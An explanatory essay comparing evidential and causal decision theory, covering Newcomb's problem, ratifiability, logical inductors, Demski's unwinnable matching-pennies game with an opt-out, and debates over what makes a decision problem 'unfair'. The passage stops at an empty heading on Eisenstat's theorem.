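# Evidential and causal decision theory in unfair environments: is the theory at fault, or the problem?

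## How evidential and causal decision theory value an action

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are two rules for choosing among actions whose results are uncertain. Under both, an agent (such as a person or a computer program) should take the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, the agent assigns each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, multiplies each number by a probability, and adds the results. The rules differ over which probability to use. EDT uses the probability the agent would assign to the outcome on learning that it takes the action, while CDT uses a probability that reflects only what the action would cause. In most everyday decisions, both rules give the same answer. Philosophers have argued about the exceptions since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by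 the physicist William Newcomb.

Some less familiar exceptions are games in which each option's payoff depends on which option the agent takes, so that whichever it takes, the other would have had a higher payoff. An agent that does badly in such a game may have reasoned wrongly about what would have happened, or the game may be one that nobody can win. Understanding why people disagree about this requires some detail about the two rules.

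An example shows why the probabilities have to vary with the action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort either way, and that he should therefore not study. He has overlooked the effect of studying on his chance of passing. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, assigns numbers to the same case. His student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. EDT and CDT agree that she should study, because studying makes passing more likely by helping to cause it.

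To compare the rules, it helps to gather everything the action does not cause into one hypothesis, K. A full K includes a claim about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does; for the student, one such K is "studying lifts my chance of passing from 20% to 90%". David Lewis, who gave CDT this form in 1981, called K a dependency hypothesis. Write u(A, K) for the payoff to expect from action A if K is true, P(K) for the agent's probability that K is true, and P(K | A) for its probability that K is true given that it takes A. Then:

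EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

The sum runs over all rival hypotheses. The letters V and U come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 used V for how welcome the news of an action would be and U for how effectively the action would get the agent what it wants.

The two sums differ only in their weights, which are P(K | A) in EDT and P(K) in CDT. If A is not evidence about K, the weights are equal and the sums are too. The rules can therefore disagree only where an action is evidence about something it does not cause. P(K | A) is the ratio of P(K and A) to P(A), which is undefined when P(A) is zero. This means EDT gives no value to an action the agent is certain it will not take, unless someone supplies a further rule. The CDT formula does not divide by P(A), so it can still value such an action.

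### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. In the version used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

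| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Here K is just the content of the opaque box, since nothing the agent does now can alter it. Suppose that the agent cares only about money and that the predictor is 99% accurate whichever way the agent chooses. For EDT, taking one box is strong evidence of a full box, and taking both is strong evidence of an empty one:

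V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box by a wide margin. With these prizes, it favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

For CDT, let p be the agent's present probability that the opaque box is full. The same p applies to both actions:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

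U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at every value of p, so a CDT agent does not need to know how accurate the predictor is.

The usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Schwarz repeats an argument of Nozick's for taking both. A friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well will advise taking both, whether the box is full or empty, and the agent can work this out without hearing from her. EDT also has the awkward consequence that an agent would pay a great deal, £100,000 in Schwarz's example, to stop someone from revealing what is in the box. If the agent saw the contents, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and its taking both is evidence that the box is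 empty. Philosophers have not settled the matter in more than fifty years, although CDT is the more common view among those who distinguish the two theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### "If I do" and "if I were to do"

The two formulas correspond to two ways of supposing that something is true. Schwarz illustrates them with Nazi Germany's attempts to build nuclear weapons. If Germany did have such weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know he did not use any. This way of supposing keeps everything we know and fits the supposition in. If Germany had got nuclear weapons in 1944, Hitler would probably have used them, and the Axis might have won. This second way imagines a world that matches the real one up to the relevant moment, departs from it just enough to make the supposition true, and then develops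 according to the ordinary laws.

A claim of the second kind is a counterfactual, which concerns what would happen if something were so, whether or not it is. In Robert Stalnaker's 1968 analysis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible world nearest to ours in which A holds. Stalnaker later applied this analysis to Newcomb's problem in a letter to Lewis. Given the predictor's record, "If I take one box, the million is there" is very probably true. But "If I were to take one box, the million would be there" is only as probable as the million already being there, because the boxes have the same contents in the nearest world where the agent takes one box as they do in the actual world.

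An action's expected payoff depends on how we suppose that the agent takes it. The conditional expectation is the expected payoff given that the agent takes the action, and the counterfactual expectation is the expected payoff if the agent were to take it. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes these as E(U | A = a) and E(U(a)) and explains them using a population. For smoking, the conditional expectation is the average payoff among people who in fact smoke, and the counterfactual expectation is the average payoff across everyone if an outside intervention made them all smoke.

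The two averages differ if a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In Schwarz's figures for this imaginary case, smoking adds 1 to a person's utility, cancer subtracts 10, and the chance of cancer is 80% among smokers and 20% among non-smokers. The conditional expectations are −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking, so EDT seems to advise against smoking. If half the population smokes, half of it gets cancer, and intervening on smoking would not change that. The counterfactual expectations are then −4 for smoking and −5 for not smoking, so CDT recommends smoking.

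Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, someone who notices that desire in herself already has all the evidence about the gene that smoking would give her. Given that knowledge, her chance of cancer is the same whether she smokes or not, so EDT, like CDT, recommends smoking. Ellery Eells made a similar argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The argument works only for agents that know enough about what causes their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites work by Simon Huttegger, the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

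In Sjölander's framework, an intervention that makes an agent do what it was going to do anyway changes nothing else, a property statisticians call consistency. So if an agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, its counterfactual result for taking both boxes is also $1,000. But the conditional and counterfactual expectations it has before acting can differ greatly. A CDT agent might give itself an even chance of either choice, and so give the opaque box an even chance of being full. Its counterfactual expectation for taking both boxes is then $501,000, while its conditional expectation is $11,000. The counterfactual figure is higher because it averages in all the cases where the box is full, and in most of those the agent goes on to take one box.

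### Narrow and broad uses of "CDT"

Some philosophers think the name "causal decision theory" is misleading because it suggests a theory about effects. Brian Hedden, following Christopher Hitchcock, proposed "counterfactual decision theory" instead, arguing that the guiding idea is to choose options that would have good outcomes if the agent took them. Gallow replies in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that no change is necessary, because the classic versions were already counterfactual. The one exception was Brian Skyrms's version, and he accepted a counterfactual restatement of it.

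Both sides in this exchange have in mind counterfactuals that follow ordinary physical cause and effect. Abram Demski, who writes about the theory of rational agents on the forum LessWrong, uses the name "CDT" more broadly. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*, he uses it for an improved theory that works with logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a computation had a different result.

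A prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program shows the difference. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways of imagining a change in one copy's choice. If the change is physical and local to one machine, the other copy's choice stays the same, and defecting is better. If the change is to the shared program's output wherever it runs, the other copy's choice changes too, and cooperating is better. The second approach belongs to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present in *Functional Decision Theory* as distinct from both CDT and EDT. It is a rival of CDT in the narrow sense, but it belongs to the family Demski has in mind because it too values an action by what would happen if the agent took it.

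From here on, "CDT" refers only to the narrow rule that holds fixed whatever the action does not physically cause. "Counterfactual-based theory" means any theory that values actions by what would happen if the agent took them, however it interprets "would". Several of Demski's arguments apply to all counterfactual-based theories, and they would look weaker than they are if read as objections to CDT alone.

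### Mixed strategies, ratifiability, exploration and logical inductors

A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. In ordinary matching pennies, two players show a coin at the same moment, and one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices, but one who tosses the coin wins half the time on average against any opponent who cannot foresee the toss.

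An option is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure of choosing it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea as an amendment to EDT, and later writers combined it with CDT's formula. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that is sure it will take both boxes gives the opaque box a 1% chance of being full. It values taking both boxes at $11,000 and taking only the opaque box at $10,000, so taking both is ratifiable. An agent sure of taking only the opaque box would value that choice at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000, so it would want to switch.

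Some problems have no ratifiable action. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper took from an old story, a man must spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, is already bound for the city where it expects him to be. As soon as he settles on one city, the other looks safer. If he can toss a coin that Death cannot predict, both cities look equally safe once he has decided to toss it, so the mixed strategy of tossing the coin is ratifiable.

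Exploration means taking actions that look inferior, with some small probability, to learn what they do. A commuter who prefers the bus but explores at a rate of 1% takes the train about once in a hundred trips, and finds out if the trains have improved. Exploration also keeps P(A) above zero for every action, so EDT's formula is always defined. But exploration can be dangerous. In Demski's "scary door" example, certain doors may hide monsters that would destroy the universe, and an agent that explores will sooner or later open one of these doors.

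A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it has worked them out, and improves those probabilities as it computes more. Before it has calculated a distant digit of π, it can give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth. As Demski summarises the standard it has to meet, no efficient method should be able to correct its beliefs systematically. A logical inductor can also estimate quantities, and *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* uses one to get a decent guess at a value that may be very hard to compute. What a deterministic program will do next is also a mathematical fact, so an agent that reasons with a logical inductor can be unsure of its own next move and can learn, over many rounds, how its moves and payoffs are related.

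### The disputed case

Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, considers such an agent in a version of matching pennies where the opponent sees its move before replying. The agent scores zero every time, but its own counterfactuals imply that the other move would have scored one. Demski was discussing Sam Eisenstat's theorem about logical inductors, whose assumptions rule out such cases. Eisenstat calls them unfair environments because the payoffs depend on the action the agent actually takes, so no agent could do well in them and a poor score isn't evidence of poor reasoning. Demski instead thinks the agent has a bad account of the counterfactuals. If the opponent can see the move, the agent gets zero whichever way it plays, so it is wrong to believe that the other move would have scored one.

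## A matching-pennies game in which every move loses

In this game, EDT and CDT agents can earn the same amount while disagreeing about what the game is worth. Once both can decline to play, the disagreement costs one of them money. For CDT in the narrow sense, how the opponent wins also matters.

In Demski's game, the agent wins 1 if its coin differs from the opponent's and 0 if the two match, and the opponent always matches. The formal setting that Demski borrows from Eisenstat's theorem also needs a payoff for the side the agent did not show. Demski thinks the most direct way to write the game down gives that side a payoff of 1:

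| | Payoff attached to heads | Payoff attached to tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in fact shows heads | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in fact shows tails | 1 | 0 |

The agent knows everything in this table, but when it chooses, it does not know which row applies, because that depends on its choice.

### What a learning agent comes to expect

Suppose the agent plays many rounds and gets its probabilities, including those for its own next move, from a logical inductor like the one in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016). Let h be the agent's probability that it will show heads this round.

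A counterfactual-based agent in this setting treats the row as settled, though unknown, and compares the two columns. It weights the top row by h and the bottom row by 1 − h:

U(heads) = h × 0 + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h

U(tails) = h × 1 + (1 − h) × 0 = h

The agent then shows the side with the higher value, which is always the side it less expected to show. If h is 0.6, heads is worth 0.4 and tails is worth 0.6, so it shows tails. If h is 0.3, heads is worth 0.7 and tails is worth 0.3, so it shows heads.

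A logical inductor learns from patterns in which statements turn out true, so h cannot stay at a value like 0.6. The agent would show tails every time, and the inductor would lower h because a forecast of 60% heads would be clearly wrong. If h then stayed at 0.3, the agent would show heads every time, and the inductor would raise h. So h settles close to 1/2, sometimes slightly above and sometimes slightly below. The agent then shows each side about half the time, in an order it cannot predict, and values each side at about 1/2.

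The agent's moves now look random, but this doesn't help because it is still a deterministic program. An opponent with enough computing power can run the program to find out each move in advance. The moves are unpredictable only to the agent and to others with no more computing power than it has.

Over 100 typical rounds, the payoffs look like this:

| | 50 rounds showing heads | 50 rounds showing tails | Average over 100 rounds |
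|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff attached to heads | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Payoff attached to tails | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Payoff the agent receives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's value for heads is the average of the whole first line, including the 50 rounds in which it showed tails. Sjölander's smoking example uses the same kind of average, taken over a whole population of smokers and non-smokers. Further play will not change the agent's value for heads. The agent has never received a payoff of 1, but it can use the payoff formula to work out the payoff it would have received for showing the other side of the coin in any past round. It also knows that it gets 0 whenever it shows heads. According to Demski, the agent doesn't care about that conditional expectation, because its rule for choosing doesn't use it.

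An EDT agent treats its own move as evidence about which row it is in. If it supposes that it shows heads, it concludes that it is in the top row, where heads pays 0. If it supposes that it shows tails, it concludes that it is in the bottom row, where tails pays 0. It is therefore indifferent between the two and may as well show heads every round. The EDT agent expects 0 and the counterfactual-based agent expects 1/2, but both get 0.

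An EDT agent that would otherwise show heads every round must sometimes explore to assign tails a value. If the opponent matches its exploratory moves too, that value is also 0. An opponent that foresees only deliberate choices will lose when the agent explores. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* describes such a game between two logical inductors, one much stronger than the other. The stronger one can work out by simulation which move the weaker one will rate highest, but it can't predict when the weaker one will explore. The weaker one also gets a small payoff if both coins show heads. In standard game theory, the only equilibrium is for both players to randomise at close to even odds. But if the weaker player explores more and more rarely, the best it can do over many rounds is to show heads and collect the small payoff, since it can fool its opponent only by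 exploring.

### An option not to play

Demski then adds a third option, declining the game and receiving 1/4. The EDT agent expects 0 from either side of the coin, so it declines. The counterfactual-based agent expects 1/2 from each side, so it keeps playing and keeps getting 0. Once both have learned how the game works, the EDT agent will earn 25 over the next 100 rounds and the counterfactual-based agent will earn nothing.

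Demski then writes that the EDT agent will keep chasing an illusory 1/2. This must be a slip, because a few sentences earlier he calculates that the EDT agent expects 0 from each side and the CDT agent expects 1/2. The CDT agent is therefore the one that will turn down the 1/4.

The opt-out matters because a decision rule only compares options. If an agent values heads and tails equally, it will choose the same way whether it values both at 0 or both at 1/2. An error that affects every option equally won't change the agent's choices until someone adds an option that the error doesn't affect. Staying out for a payment of 1/4 is such an option, because its value doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

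### Seeing the coin and predicting it

Demski describes the agent that keeps playing as a CDT agent, using "CDT" in the same broad sense as in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. Whether an agent following CDT in the narrow sense would also expect 1/2 depends on how the opponent comes to match the agent's coin.

In the seeing version, the agent puts down its coin, and the opponent looks at it and puts down a matching one. A causal graph of this version has an arrow from the agent's move to the opponent's coin, and arrows from both to the payoff. To value heads, a CDT agent supposes that something sets its move to heads and follows the arrows forward. The opponent sees heads and shows heads, so the payoff is 0, and it is also 0 for tails. Playing is therefore worth 0 under both CDT and EDT, so both agents take the 1/4.

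The ordinary table for matching pennies can obscure this because it treats "the opponent shows heads" and "the opponent shows tails" as states with fixed probabilities. This repeats the mistake of the student who decided not to study. Schwarz's chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that the states in a decision table should be independent of the acts, and that the two theories require different kinds of independence. CDT requires that the acts have no causal influence on the states, while EDT requires that the acts provide no evidence about them. An opponent that sees the move and copies it violates both requirements, so neither theory permits the table.

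In the predicting version, the opponent predicted yesterday what the agent would show, and its coin is already lying face down. The graph now begins with the agent's decision rule, meaning whatever about the agent fixes its move. One arrow runs from the decision rule to the move. Another runs from the decision rule to the opponent's prediction, and a third from the prediction to the opponent's coin. The move and the coin each have an arrow to the payoff, but no arrow runs from the move to the coin. MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem in much the same way.

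A CDT agent again supposes that something sets its move to heads. This cuts only the arrow from its decision rule to its move, so the opponent's coin doesn't change. If the agent thinks the coin is equally likely to show either side, it values each move at 1/2 and turns down the 1/4. An EDT agent leaves all the arrows in place and treats its move as evidence. If it shows heads, its decision rule leads to heads, so the opponent predicted heads and the opponent's coin shows heads too. The agent therefore values either move at 0 and takes the 1/4. The predicting version closely resembles Death in Damascus, with the opponent in Death's place and a payment for avoiding both cities.

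| Value of showing either side | Opponent sees the move | Opponent predicts the move perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0 | 0 |
| CDT, with even odds on a hidden coin | 0 | 1/2 |
| Functional decision theory | 0 | 0 |

Functional decision theory is in the table because it uses counterfactuals and still declines to play. In MacDermott and colleagues' account, an agent following it supposes a change to its decision rule instead of its move. In the predicting version, the decision rule has arrows to both the opponent's prediction and the agent's move, so changing the rule changes both coins, and they still match. The expectation of 1/2 comes from holding the opponent's coin fixed while varying the agent's move, which only some counterfactual-based theories do.

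Demski describes his opponent as seeing the agent's move, but the formal game in Eisenstat's setting has the payoffs of the predicting version. Payoffs in that setting are a function of the agent's moves, so anyone can calculate the payoff for a move the agent did not make. The opponent isn't a separate player, so its behaviour has to be part of the function. The most direct way to include it is to have the function compute the agent program's actual move and use that as the opponent's coin. If the program plays heads, the opponent's coin shows heads. It still shows heads when someone puts "tails" into the function in place of the agent's move, because it depends on what the program actually does. The coins then differ, and the function gives 1. The opponent's coin stays fixed while the agent's move varies, just as it would if the opponent had put it down the day before.

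Demski notes that the setting allows any function, so one that gives 0 for both heads and tails would be equally acceptable. It would represent an opponent that sees the move and copies it. A counterfactual-based agent that knew this function would value each side at 0 and take the 1/4. The two functions agree on every payoff the agent receives and differ only over moves it did not make. Demski's complaint about the agent's counterfactuals is, in effect, that the game uses the wrong function for a player who can see the coin.

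The agent cannot tell from past rounds which version it is in, because the coins match every time in both, but an experiment could distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the probabilities EDT needs can be estimated by watching similar agents choose, while those CDT needs require something like a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the actions. Suppose an outsider made many copies of the agent show heads or tails at random. If the opponent sees each coin, it will match every one, and the copies will win nothing. If it has already put down its coin based on what each copy would have chosen, its coin will differ from the assigned one about half the time, and the copies will win 1/2 on average.

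MacDermott and colleagues add that the trial works only if the opponent could not foresee the assignments. If the opponent foresaw them too, the copies would win nothing, and the experimenter would conclude that the opponent's coin is an effect of the move. Demski similarly argues in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* that an agent experimenting with its own actions will mistake other causes of those actions for their effects. An agent that learned its counterfactuals from such experiments, instead of from a formula, would value both sides at 0.

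*Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT EDT* contains a theorem that covers this kind of agreement. Under its assumptions, the same mixed strategies are consistent choices for EDT and for CDT. One assumption is that nothing except the agent's choice of mixed strategy determines its action. Other things may be correlated with how the randomising turns out only if they are downstream of it. An opponent that sees the coin satisfies this assumption, because its reply comes after the move. An opponent that knows in advance how the randomising will turn out violates it, because the source of its knowledge must come before the move.

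### Opponents that are sometimes wrong

Real predictors make mistakes, so let q > 1/2 be the probability that the opponent's coin matches the agent's, whichever side the agent shows. Let c be the payment for declining. The opponent still predicts the agent's choice without seeing it.

For an EDT agent, showing either side means a probability q of getting 0 and a probability 1 − q of getting 1:

V(heads) = V(tails) = 1 − q

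It plays if 1 − q is greater than c.

For a CDT agent, let t be its present probability that the opponent's hidden coin shows tails. Showing heads wins if the coin shows tails, and showing tails wins if it shows heads:

U(heads) = t

U(tails) = 1 − t

The two values add up to 1, so at least one side is always worth 1/2 or more, whatever the agent believes about the opponent and however accurate the opponent is. The agent therefore plays whenever c is below 1/2.

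EDT and CDT agents thus both play if c is below 1 − q, and only the CDT agent plays if c is between 1 − q and 1/2. If c is above 1/2, the EDT agent declines, and so does a CDT agent that gives the hidden coin even odds. The table gives average winnings over 100 rounds for such a CDT agent.

| Accuracy q | Opt-out c | EDT agent | CDT agent | EDT winnings | CDT winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | declines | plays | 25 | 0 |
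| 0.7 | 0.25 | plays | plays | 30 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | declines | plays | 40 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | declines | declines | 60 | 60 |

Against an opponent that is right 70% of the time, playing earns 0.3 a round on average. That beats an opt-out of 0.25, so both agents are right to play, although the CDT agent expects to earn 0.5. With an opt-out of 0.4, the CDT agent still expects 0.5 and still plays, so it earns 0.1 a round less than it would by opting out. In general, playing earns c − (1 − q) a round less than opting out. For CDT agents with even odds, this shortfall can approach but not reach q − 1/2. It can therefore be almost 0.5 a round against a perfect predictor, and almost 0.01 against one that is right 51% of the time.

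The upper limit of 1/2 applies only if the CDT agent gives the hidden coin even odds, as the learning agent does once its forecasts have settled. An agent with lopsided beliefs may play at higher values of c. Suppose q is 0.7 and the agent is 90% sure it will show heads. The opponent's coin then shows tails with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, so the agent values heads at 0.34 and tails at 0.66. It will turn down 0.6 to play tails. Once it becomes sure that it will show tails, however, it thinks the opponent's coin probably shows tails too, so it prefers heads. Beliefs like these are unstable, but an agent that acts before revising them will lose money that an agent with even odds would have kept.

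Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, apply the same reasoning to a seller with two boxes, in a case they call Adversarial Offer. Each box costs $1, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Under EDT, buying a box is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so the buyer should refuse. Under CDT, at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of holding the money, so buying it is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and the buyer should take it. If the seller predicts that the buyer will refuse, she fills both boxes, which only raises the value of buying under CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the case resembles Death in Damascus and, even more closely, Spencer and Wells's Frustrater, though neither involves an expected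 loss of money.

Their numbers fit the matching-pennies formula. If we treat the $3 prize as 1, the dollar that the buyer keeps by refusing is worth 1/3. This lies between 1 − q = 1/4 and 1/2, so the theories disagree. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that a seller who is right with probability 1/2 + ε can profit from a CDT buyer by choosing a prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). If she is right 55% of the time, she can offer $2.10. A CDT buyer will then value one of the boxes at least $0.05 above its price, but buyers will lose $0.055 on average.

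So the opponent needs only a slight advantage over chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are at least this predictable, even when others can exploit their predictability. They cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponent's earlier moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. Anyone who knows the source code of a deterministic computer program can in principle predict its moves perfectly.

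An agent does better if it can toss a coin the opponent cannot foresee, because the opponent then matches it only half the time and playing actually earns 1/2 a round. An EDT agent facing a good predictor has a clear reason to toss the coin, since it values tossing at 1/2 and deliberately showing heads at only 1 − q. It will now play for any c below 1/2, as a CDT agent does. A CDT agent that already values both sides at 1/2 calculates that the toss gains it nothing. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, such agents never strictly prefer to randomise, and one that breaks ties in a fixed way, such as alphabetically, can still lose money to a good predictor.

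## The case that the environment is at fault

In the matching-pennies game without an opt-out, an agent scores 0 if it always shows heads, always shows tails, alternates between them, or follows any other plan that its opponent can see or foresee. Since 0 is the highest score anyone can get, it is no evidence that an agent reasons badly, and the game can't be used to tell good reasoners from bad ones.

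According to Demski, Eisenstat talked about such cases in roughly this way in 2018. The agent only looks bad if we judge it by the payoffs attached to moves it did not make. Over 100 typical rounds, the payoffs attached to heads add up to 50, but an agent that showed heads every time would have got 0, because its opponent would also have shown heads every time.

Researchers who study learning define "regret" as the gap between what an agent earns and what some alternative would have earned. Here the agent's regret is 50 if the alternative is a line in the payoff table, and 0 if it is something an agent could actually do. People who blame the environment think only the second figure matters.

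Those who blame the environment can admit that the agent is wrong to expect 1/2 from each side. They can still hold that the mistake doesn't reduce its payoff, because it would also get 0 with correct beliefs.

### Two meanings of "unfair"

People use "unfair" for two features of a decision problem. Eisenstat used it for action-dependent payoffs, where the payoff of an option, even one the agent does not take, depends on which option the agent takes. Yudkowsky and Soares use it for algorithm-dependent payoffs, where two agents who behave alike get different payoffs because they reason differently.

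The first meaning can be stated exactly using r(b, a), the payoff attached to option b when the agent in fact takes option a. The agent receives r(a, a). Payoffs are action-dependent if r(b, a) changes with a while b stays the same. In matching pennies against a predictor, r(heads, heads) is 0 and r(heads, tails) is 1, so the payoffs are action-dependent. Payoffs are algorithm-dependent if two agents both take option a and one gets more because of how it arrived at a.

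The two features can occur separately. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards agents who follow the rule "pick the option that comes first in the alphabet" and punishes everyone else. Someone who picks an apple over a pear because she prefers apples is punished, even though following the rule would have led to the same choice. Another judge might fine an agent for any action it takes as an experiment, but not for the same action taken as its considered choice. The Troll Bridge puzzle has a judge of this kind.

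| Problem | Action-dependent payoffs? | Algorithm-dependent payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor | Yes. Taking both boxes would pay $1,001,000 if the agent in fact takes one, and pays $1,000 if it in fact takes both | No. Everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 |
| Matching pennies against a perfect predictor | Yes. Heads would pay 1 if the agent in fact shows tails, and pays 0 if it in fact shows heads | No. Everyone who shows heads gets 0 |
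| A judge who pays only those who choose alphabetically | No. The judge looks at the agent's rule, whichever option it takes | Yes |
| A judge who punishes exploration | No. The fine is the same whichever option the agent tries | Yes |

Newcomb's problem is therefore unfair in Eisenstat's sense and fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, which is largely why the two sides talk past each other. Defenders of CDT complain that the problem penalizes rational agents, since taking both boxes pays badly only for those who are going to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor punishes people who take two boxes, whatever their reasons, and that an agent only has to take one box predictably to get the million. Both descriptions are correct, and the disagreement is about which kind of unfairness excuses a low score.

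For Yudkowsky and Soares, the difference is that an agent can choose what it does but may not be able to choose which decision procedure it runs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* rejects this. The commenter argues that the predictor in Newcomb's problem pays less to people who pick the most useful option in their situation, and that because "useful" is a causal idea, the predictor is targeting people who maximise causal expected utility. This seems to misdescribe whom the predictor targets, because someone who takes both boxes on a whim gets the same $1,000, and a CDT agent that had bound itself beforehand to take one box would get the million.

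An investigator can detect algorithm-dependent payoffs by sending in two agents that act alike and comparing what they receive. No test of this kind can reveal action-dependent payoffs, because they involve amounts that no agent receives. In matching pennies, for example, each agent wins the same amount under either payoff function, but only the function for a predicting opponent has action-dependent payoffs. Anyone who calls the game unfair in Eisenstat's sense is therefore assuming something about what the agent would have won by making the other move.

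### No theory wins everywhere

Yudkowsky and Soares think functional decision theory (FDT) is better than both EDT and CDT, but concede that no theory can outperform every other in every setting. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT, or only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and an FDT agent would then lose. They therefore limit their claim to "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

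The definition is informal, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe one obstacle to making it exact. Suppose Fiona follows FDT and Carl follows CDT. A judge keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Everyone who takes a given action gets the same payoff, so the judge seems to care only about behaviour. Yet Fiona always loses, while Carl can win by choosing a different action. Yudkowsky and Soares think Fiona's score in this game should be compared with Carl's score in a game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl. They don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

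A simple repair here is to let the judge copy whoever is playing. That removes the bias against one theory and makes the game fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, but it also turns the game into matching pennies against a perfect predictor, which neither Fiona nor Carl can win.

Fairness is also hard to define in games with several players, because prejudice can enter through a third party. Suppose that Ann refuses to cooperate with redheads, and Bob cooperates only with people he expects Ann to cooperate with. Bob responds only to Ann's predicted actions, but redheads still do badly against him. A formal definition would have to rule out prejudice in the players whose behaviour Bob relies on, in the players they rely on, and so on. No such definition is generally accepted.

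In 2026, people on LessWrong argued over whether it is legitimate to set unfair problems aside at all. A blogger called Bentham's Bulldog had criticised FDT, partly by describing cases in which it does badly. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that unfair problems cancel out. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may take or leave $1,000, and a predictor gives $1,000,000 to those it expects to leave the $1,000. The post compares this with four other problems:

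| Problem | Who gets the $1,000,000 | FDT agent's total | CDT agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Agents who leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | Agents who would take the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | Agents who would leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A gift for CDT | Agents who use CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
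| A gift for FDT | Agents who use FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The totals for Revenge and Apology assume that the predictor simulates the agent and misleads the simulated agent into thinking it faces the ordinary problem. To score a theory, we multiply its total in each problem by that problem's weight and add the results. If Revenge and Apology have equal weights, together they add the same amount to both theories' scores, and so do the two gifts if their weights are equal. The scores then differ only because of Newcomb's problem, and FDT's is higher by $999,000 times that problem's weight.

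This argument depends on equal weights. If the two gifts still cancel but Revenge has more weight than Apology, CDT does better when the difference is more than 0.999 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. The post's reason for equal weights is that the problems mirror each other, but this doesn't show that they are equally common. A person surrounded by enemies of FDT would have good reason to weight them differently.

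Another example in the comments shows how hard it is to judge an agent on "the dilemma at hand". It combines a small Newcomb's problem, with stakes of $1 and $1,000, and a Revenge problem, with stakes of $1 million and $1 billion. The outcome of the Revenge problem depends on what the agent would do in the small one. An FDT agent that might be in either will take both boxes in the small problem, because doing so could cost it about $1,000 there but earn it $1 billion in the Revenge problem. Its choice in the small problem therefore depends on which other problems it thinks it may be facing.

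### What Eisenstat's theorem assumes

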